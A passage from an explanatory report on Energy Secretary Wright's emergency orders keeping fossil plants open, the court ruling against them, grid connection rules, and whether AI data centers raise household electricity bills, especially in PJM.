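| Eddystone, units 3 and 4 | Pennsylvania | Oil and gas | 760 |
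| Centralia, unit 2 | Washington | Coal | 730 |
| Stanton, unit 1 | Florida | Coal | 453 |
| Craig, unit 1 | Colorado | Coal | 446 |
| F.B. Culley, unit 2 | Indiana | Coal | 103 |

The orders can buy some time, but they cannot supply enough power for the growth in AI data centers. The plants they cover can produce about 4.8 gigawatts in total, less than a tenth of the data center capacity already online. The three in MISO's territory account for 2.4 gigawatts of that, while MISO expects 8 to 14 gigawatts of new data centers in two years.

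### What the orders cost and whether they prevented blackouts

None of the utilities had asked for an order, according to *The health harms of keeping fossil fuel plants from retiring* (Kelly, Jagetia and Hauser, 2026), an analysis for the Environmental Defense Fund. CenterPoint asked DOE not to renew the order for its Culley plant, calling an extension "neither practical nor financially responsible", but DOE renewed the order.

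The plants have run very unevenly. Campbell produced about half of its maximum possible output between June and December 2025. But two of the six plants then under orders generated nothing in the first quarter of 2026, according to *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* (Howland, 2026). Schahfer's unit 18 had still not produced any power under its orders by the end of June.

Estimates of the cost also vary. A lawyer for Consumers Energy told the court in May 2026 that Campbell's net cost was $43 million. By September new financial filings put the cost at about $259 million, and by November the company said it had spent more than $300 million, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. Spending is higher than net cost because a plant earns some money back by selling power. Howland (2026), in *DOE emergency orders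 are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?*, reported in June that the environmental group Sierra Club estimated the cost for all the plants together at about $550 million a year. The Sierra Club (2026) found that most of the owners have asked permission to pass their net costs on to customers.

A DOE spokesperson claimed that the orders had "prevented blackouts and likely saved hundreds of lives", especially during the winter storms of early 2026, according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). Campbell supplied more than 650 megawatts every day from January 21 to February 1. On January 24, MISO declared an energy emergency and moved to the second of three alert levels, so the grid was under strain.

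To prove that Campbell prevented a blackout, though, DOE would need to show that MISO would have run out of other options without those 650 megawatts. An operator at the second level can still call on emergency generators, import power and ask customers to use less. The figures DOE has cited show that Campbell helped. It may also have prevented a blackout, but the figures don't prove that it did. The claim is much harder to believe for the plants that generated nothing that quarter.

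### The court decision

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order in the federal appeals court in Washington. At the May 2026 hearing, the government's lawyer, Robert Stander, argued that the Secretary did not have to wait for a blackout and that Congress had left it to him to decide "how much risk is too much risk". Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what would limit that power. Stander said an order needed substantial evidence in proportion to its scope.

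On September 11, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* that Wright had exceeded his authority. Judge Pillard, writing for a unanimous panel, read the wording of section 202(c) as covering only a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action. She also took the emergency power to be a last resort, because Congress put it right after two other provisions, one that helps utilities plan together voluntarily and one that lets FERC order a connection when a state or utility requests it.

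She also relied on history. For almost a century, states have decided which power plants to build and close, and the federal government had used section 202(c) only for short crises. Under Wright's reading, she wrote, DOE could "pick its preferred power sources" in any state. The court therefore held that DOE must identify a danger that requires action by DOE rather than the states. Wright had shown only a possible shortfall, without specifying how severe or likely it was, or where and when it would happen, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*.

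This reasoning makes emergency orders hard to justify on the basis of AI. Wright's reference to "unexpected" growth fits the law's wording about sudden demand, but a large data center takes years to plan and build, and a utility can refuse to connect it until there is enough power, so states usually have time to respond. An order would be easier to defend if a plant's closure threatened a specific area within months and the state had failed to act.

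On October 26, DOE asked the court to rehear the case, saying the judges were wrong to require deference to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request, arguing that the ruling limited DOE's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*.

On November 13, without waiting for the outcome, Wright issued a seventh order, which keeps Campbell available until February 12, 2027. The court had struck down only the first, which had expired in August 2025. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) states that the original emergency conditions persist and cites the previous winter's storms. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ruling, and it fits poorly with MISO's own statement in 2026 that it had ample supply for the coming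 year, which appears in E&E News' *Upbeat grid outlook for central US undercuts Trump rationale*. NERC still rates the region at high risk over the next five years, but the court said states should plan for problems on that timescale.

### Connecting data centers to the grid

Before a large data center connects to the grid, engineers have to study its effect on the network, and someone has to pay for any upgrades. In October 2025 Wright directed FERC to consider a national rule for users above 20 megawatts. FERC would regulate how these users connect to the transmission network. Users that brought their own generation or agreed to cut their use when power was short would get faster studies. Wright asked for final action by April 30, 2026.

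The main objection was again that states regulate retail sales and have traditionally overseen how customers connect. Supporters of Wright's proposal can answer that a gigawatt data center connects directly to interstate transmission lines and may affect the supply of several states. But the data center is still a customer buying electricity, and if FERC could set the terms of its connection, factories and other large users would come under federal control too.

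FERC avoided most of this dispute. On June 18, 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for data centers and other large users. It gave them 30 days to report whether they had enough supply and 60 days to answer the orders, according to Power for Tomorrow, an advocacy group that welcomed the decision to treat each market separately. PJM, the operator for the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, has the most to explain because its latest capacity auction fell 6.6 gigawatts short.

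Wright praised the orders, although FERC had not adopted the national rule he proposed. The commission left open the possibility of writing one later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. The orders are probably safer legally than a national rule, because FERC already regulates the operators' rules. But the June orders do not cover most of the Southeast, which has no regional operator, even though data centers are also growing quickly there.

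### Building power plants beside data centers

A data center can also get electricity from a plant next door. This can avoid a long wait for new transmission lines, but the effect on other electricity users depends on whether the plant is new.

Suppose a 1,000-megawatt nuclear plant has been selling all its power to the grid, and a new data center beside it takes 800 megawatts. The grid now has 800 megawatts less for other customers, as it would if the data center had been built elsewhere on the grid. When the reactor shuts down for refuelling, the data center may need 800 megawatts from the grid, so the grid operator has to keep enough supply and transmission ready. If the developer builds a new 800-megawatt plant instead, other customers lose no power while it runs, but the grid still has to provide backup unless the data center agrees to shut down whenever its plant does.

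New generation is therefore much better for other customers, and DOE asks for it from developers on its own land. But these developers have to join the same queue for gas turbines as utilities, and they can bid up the price of the turbines utilities need.

### Nuclear power

Wright wants nuclear plants to eventually supply much of the power, and his department has started with existing reactors. In November 2025 it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. DOE is also backing the restart of Palisades in Michigan with a loan guarantee from the Biden administration. When Wright renewed the Campbell order in August 2025, he noted that Palisades was due to start up by the end of that year, but in May 2026 he wrote that it was still unavailable. A restart should be the easiest kind of nuclear project,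 so this delay is a bad sign for the schedules of new reactors.

DOE runs a pilot programme that lets companies build test reactors of new designs with DOE authorization instead of a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Participants include Oklo, whose board Wright used to sit on. Trump set a goal of having at least three test reactors reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. Criticality is an engineering milestone but a poor measure of progress on electricity, because a reactor can reach it without generating any. A company would still have to build a full-sized plant, get it licensed for commercial use and show that it runs reliably.

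Large reactors are a more familiar technology but even slower to build. In October 2025 the government announced a partnership with the owners of the reactor maker Westinghouse to build at least $80 billion worth of them. Building them will probably take about a decade, which is too long for data centers that need power in 2027.

### Wind, solar and the cancelled grants

Wright repeated his objection to wind and solar when he announced the seventh Campbell order, saying that Americans deserve reliable electricity "regardless of whether the wind is blowing or the sun is shining". NERC shares part of this concern, warning that MISO could run short in spring and autumn if wind and solar output drops while other plants are closed for maintenance. Data centers that run day and night make the problem harder, and most grid batteries can cover only a few hours.

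The reply is that solar panels and batteries are the quickest large source of supply to add, and AI companies want power now. DOE's reliability report supports this, perhaps unintentionally. Of the 209 gigawatts of new capacity that its analysts expected by 2030, only 22 were firm power, the kind that can run at any hour. Most of the rest was solar, wind and batteries. Solar farms cannot replace a gas plant on a winter night, but they can save fuel during the day and help meet summer peaks while developers wait for gas turbines. If AI is as urgent as Wright believes, he has a strong reason to speed these projects up, even though they cannot supply all the power needed.

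Instead, in October 2025 his department cancelled about $7.6 billion in grants for 223 projects, saying they were not economically viable or did not meet the country's energy needs. The cancelled projects were overwhelmingly in states that had voted against Trump in 2024. In January 2026, in a case about several of the grants, a federal judge ruled that choosing which grants to cancel based on how states had voted violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Some of the cancelled money was for improving the grid, which would have helped deliver electricity from any source, including the gas and nuclear plants that Wright prefers.

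## Do data centers raise household electricity bills, and who should pay?

American electricity prices were 6.7 percent higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to Heatmap's *U.S. Electricity Prices Keep Rising*. Prices have risen at about that rate in most of the past five years, so the trend began before most of the AI building boom. But the yearly average rose by 21 percent in New Jersey and 25 percent in Washington, D.C., both in the territory of the grid operator PJM. Many voters blame data centers, but Wright blames state energy policies and says data centers will help.

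### What Wright has claimed

In January 2026 Wright told Fox Business that data centers are "not the cause of rising electricity prices" and "can be a key part of the solution". He blamed states that had rushed to close their coal plants. He said technology companies "very much want" to pay for the grid upgrades they need, according to Mishra (2026) in *Energy Secretary Wright Defends Data Centers*. He also backed President Trump's plan for an auction that would force the companies to pay for new power plants.

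He repeated the denial at a news conference in February, saying "Americans are not paying higher prices because of data centers" (Levy, 2026, *Politicians scramble on data centers after putting their voters on the hook*). In July he went further, calling data centers "the greatest tool we have right now to stop the rise of electricity prices". By October he was calling them a "massive force to reduce the price of electricity". *Data Centers and Electricity Prices* (McDonald, 2026) contrasts that statement with midterm election ads claiming the opposite.

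Wright had already made a similar claim in January, when he said that "demand growth is actually the way to drive down the price" (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*). But in January he said data centers *could* help, and he talked at length about companies paying their own way. His July claim was more confident and included no such condition.

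### How a data center can lower bills

Wright's argument rests on how utilities set prices. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) explain in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that retail electricity prices reflect average costs. Higher demand can therefore lower them.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year for wires, poles and existing plants, and sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year. Its customers pay $60 per megawatt-hour toward those costs. Then a new data center starts using 2 million megawatt-hours a year. It pays for all the new plants and lines it needs, plus the same rate toward the old costs as everyone else. The $600 million is now spread over 12 million megawatt-hours, or $50 each, so a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year saves $100 a year.

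If the utility instead spends another $200 million a year on equipment for the data center and charges it to all customers, the fixed cost rises to about $67 per megawatt-hour, and the same household pays $67 more a year. If the data center pays for its own equipment but contributes nothing to the existing fixed costs, the household's bill stays the same. So for data centers to bring bills down, as Wright promises, they have to pay more than the costs they cause.

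### How a data center can raise bills

Even a data center that pays for all the power it uses can make electricity more expensive for other people if supply is short. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available in a future year. All winners get the same capacity price, which depends on the most expensive offer PJM needs to accept.

A hypothetical grid needs 100,000 megawatts, and enough plant owners will accept $50 per megawatt per day to supply it. Data centers then add 5,000 megawatts of demand, and the owners of the only remaining plants charge $300. Every plant now gets $300, so the yearly cost rises from $1.8 billion to $11.5 billion. The data centers pay only about $0.5 billion of that. The other customers pay six times as much as before, though they use no more electricity.

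The high price should eventually attract new power plants, but most take longer to build than data centers. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, asked what can be done when technology companies "can simply outbid grandma for power in the short run".

Something like this has happened in PJM, which serves 67 million people. Its capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The latest auction, in July 2026, set a price of $325 for the year beginning in June 2028.

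That comes to about $9.90 a month for each kilowatt. If a household draws three kilowatts when the grid is at its peak, perhaps on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on, its share is about $30 a month, compared with less than $3 at the 2024 price. The three kilowatts are an assumption, and many customers pay less because their utilities own plants or have long-term contracts. But the result is close to NRDC's estimate that recent auctions have added as much as $20 to $30 to monthly bills in parts of the region.

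The July auction again hit the price cap that PJM had agreed with its states' governors. The price was 2.5 percent lower than in the previous auction because the cap had fallen slightly, not because supply had improved. PJM estimates that without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 in most of the region, or about $51 a month for the same household. The cap protects customers for now, but PJM warns that it can discourage investment in new plants. The auction ended 6.8 gigawatts short of PJM's reliability target.

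### Evidence from the states and PJM

Wright's best evidence comes from comparing states. Plautz and Marshall report that an analysis of federal data found residential electricity prices fell between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew most. In North Dakota and New Mexico, demand grew by more than 10 percent and rates fell more than in other states. Prices stayed fairly flat even in Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world.

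Two studies from groups sympathetic to data centers reach similar conclusions. Charles River Associates, a consultancy working for the main lobby group of investor-owned utilities, found that data centers had raised rates only in PJM. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, says the data do not support blaming data centers for higher prices. According to Independent Women (2026), which agrees with that conclusion, the institute also cautions that this could change as construction speeds up.

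The state comparison counts all growth in demand, including from new factories and residents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data centers. It also can't show whether demand growth or low prices came first, because a company looking for a site will prefer a state where power is already cheap.

The best evidence against Wright comes from PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, which checks whether the market is competitive. It estimated what each auction would have cost without existing and expected data centers. In July, its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38 percent, to data centers. Over four auctions, it attributed $29.4 billion to them, or 46 percent. For the household above, data centers therefore account for at most about $11 of the $30 a month, and probably less, because data centers pay some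 of the $6.3 billion for their own capacity.

The monitor's figures also show that data centers are only part of the problem. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Data centers added $11.11 of that through capacity prices, which would be about $9 a month for a household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours. Most of the increase came from the price of energy itself, which spiked in January. The monitor did not estimate how much data centers raised energy and transmission prices, as Utility Dive (2026) points out, so their total effect could be larger. The monitor's estimate could also be too high, because plant owners might have closed more plants if they had not expected the new demand.

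PJM's explanation in July was that demand "continues to grow faster than electricity supply" (PJM, 2026). Its auction report attributes the latest increase in forecast demand mostly to new large loads (very big electricity users). In 2025, PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which reduced the supply that counts in the auction.

The two sets of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the state comparison ends in 2024 and PJM's capacity price did not jump until June 2025. Before then, many grids had spare capacity, so new customers could share the existing costs without causing a shortage. North Dakota, for example, had plenty of gas, coal and cheap wind power, and new users absorbed some of the surplus wind. Ryan Hledik of the consultancy Brattle Group says this kind of spare capacity is now shrinking.

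The effect on bills also depends on how the market is designed. A shortage automatically raises what every power plant earns in PJM, but not in much of the Southeast and West, where utilities own their plants and charge customers for the cost of running them.

Wright's February claim therefore reasonably described much of the country up to 2024, but it was wrong about PJM, where about a fifth of Americans live. Some of his opponents exaggerate the price increases. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a 267 percent increase, but that figure came from wholesale prices at particular points on the grid near data centers, not from household bills. PolitiFact found that she had misrepresented the data, but noted that data centers are a big cause of higher residential prices in some areas.

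### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Wright and his critics agree that technology companies should pay their fair share, but disagree about what that includes. "Fair share" is "a pretty squishy term", Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Levy. It could mean only the cost of the plants and lines built for a data center. Some consumer advocates also include the higher prices that its demand causes for everyone else, which would make the bill much larger.

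The administration's answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, 2026. According to Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump admits the hyperscalers ‘need some PR help’*, they agreed to:

- build or buy new power supply for their data centers
- pay for the grid upgrades they need
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states
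- make backup generators available in emergencies
- hire locally

They also promised to pay for the power and equipment brought online for them "whether they use the electricity or not", according to a White House fact sheet quoted by POWER Magazine. This promise is valuable because, without it, a utility's other customers could have to pay for a plant built for a data center that never opens.

The pledge would address both ways that data centers can raise bills if new supply arrives when the data center does. Companies would pay for their own equipment, and the new supply would prevent a shortage. If the supply comes three years later, other customers would pay the higher capacity price in the meantime.

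The pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. Experts told Boak and Daly that the federal government probably could not enforce it, because states regulate most electricity supply. Lena Moffitt of the environmental group Evergreen Action said customers have no way to check whether companies keep their promises. Trevor Higgins of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the pledge "vague and largely meaningless". The main utility lobby group welcomed it.

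In July, Trump announced that more than 200 governors, utilities, data center developers and others had joined the pledge. It remained voluntary, according to *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI* (Worland, 2026). The new members could still make it more useful, because a utility can write the promises into a contract and a state regulator can enforce the rates it approves. In March, Plautz and Marshall counted more than 60 existing or proposed special rates for large users. Congress is also working on legal protections, according to *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026).

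Four months after the signing, new supply in PJM was still far behind demand. In the July auction, expected data center demand was about 4,400 megawatts higher than in the previous auction, while new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 megawatts. This doesn't show that any company broke its promise, since plants take years to build and companies can buy power outside the auction.

The market monitor wants PJM to remove data centers from the main auction and make them buy capacity in a separate one, so that their demand no longer raises the price for everyone else. Wright supported a similar auction in January. The monitor's proposal would do more for households than the pledge because it wouldn't depend on companies volunteering to pay.

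### Public opposition and New York's ban

Wright warned Congress in April that public hostility to AI was growing, "particularly across rural America". His solution was better communication: "We need to change the public perception of AI." At the same hearing, Representative Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, told him that her region had more political signs against AI than for candidates. The research firm Data Center Watch found that opponents had blocked about $18 billion of data center projects over two years and delayed another $46 billion, FedScoop reported.

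On June 30, at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington, Wright urged the industry to "respect" the concerns of data center critics. "There's nothing wrong with them," he said of the critics, adding that they had "just heard one side of the story". Combs reports in *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics* that Wright also predicted a grassroots information campaign would eventually "roll over the opposition". Gallup had recently found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers near their homes.

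Talking to people honestly is good advice, and it may help where they have heard exaggerated claims. But it rests on the view that opposition is mainly a misunderstanding. A New Jersey family whose electricity price has risen by a fifth has a real problem that better marketing won't solve.

Two weeks later, on July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York banned for one year the construction of data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Hochul said that unchecked expansion threatened to raise bills and deplete natural resources. *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S* (Bove, 2026) reported that Maine's legislature had approved a ban in April. New York, however, was the first state to put one into effect.

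Wright replied on Fox News the next day that Hochul "has it exactly backward". He blamed New York's high prices on its fracking ban, its blocking of a gas pipeline and a climate law that requires a move away from fossil fuels. Common Dreams' *Contrary to Evidence, Trump Energy Secretary Says Data Centers Are Best Tool* cited PJM's auction results in response, but these are weak evidence here because New York is not in PJM.

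A better objection comes from Wright's own description of energy in New York as "extremely expensive" and "now sparse". A large new user is most likely to raise prices in a state with little spare power, at least until someone builds new plants. Wright can answer that New York could fix the shortage by allowing more gas. That may be true, but it's a reason to build the supply first. The ban is also too broad, because it stops developers who would bring their own power and help pay for the existing grid.

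### Who is to blame for higher prices?

Democrats want data center companies to cover all the costs they cause. "Ultimately, I think we have to get to a place where they pay everything," Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio told federal regulators in February. Wright usually replies that Democrats focus on data centers to "escape blame" for policies against fossil fuels. Closing plants does reduce supply, and 2.9 gigawatts less coal capacity won in PJM's July auction than in the previous one, mainly because plants retired or converted to gas. But gas capacity rose by 5.6 gigawatts in the same auction, so the loss of coal doesn't explain why PJM is still short.

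Wright also blames wind and solar. He told the Washington Examiner (*Wright backs Trump argument blaming renewables for rising electricity prices*) that Trump was "correct" to say states relying heavily on renewables were seeing record price increases. Clean energy advocates answer that some of the states with the cheapest electricity have built a lot of wind and solar. NRDC points to Texas, where wholesale prices fell by more than 70 percent between the summers of 2023 and 2024, and credits solar power and batteries for the drop. North Dakota supports Wright's claim about growing demand, but cheap wind was one reason prices fell there.

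Steve Clemmer of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental and science advocacy group, argues that the administration is itself raising bills by keeping expensive coal plants open. Wright says the plants protect against blackouts.

Wright has not persuaded all conservatives either. In *Energy Secretary Wright Says Data Centers Will Bring Power Prices Down*, an article for the right-wing magazine The New American, Kyrylenko (2026) agrees with him that green energy policies have raised prices but calls his claim that data centers will lower them "bewildering". Wright answers such doubts with the argument about spreading fixed costs, which works best on a grid with spare power.
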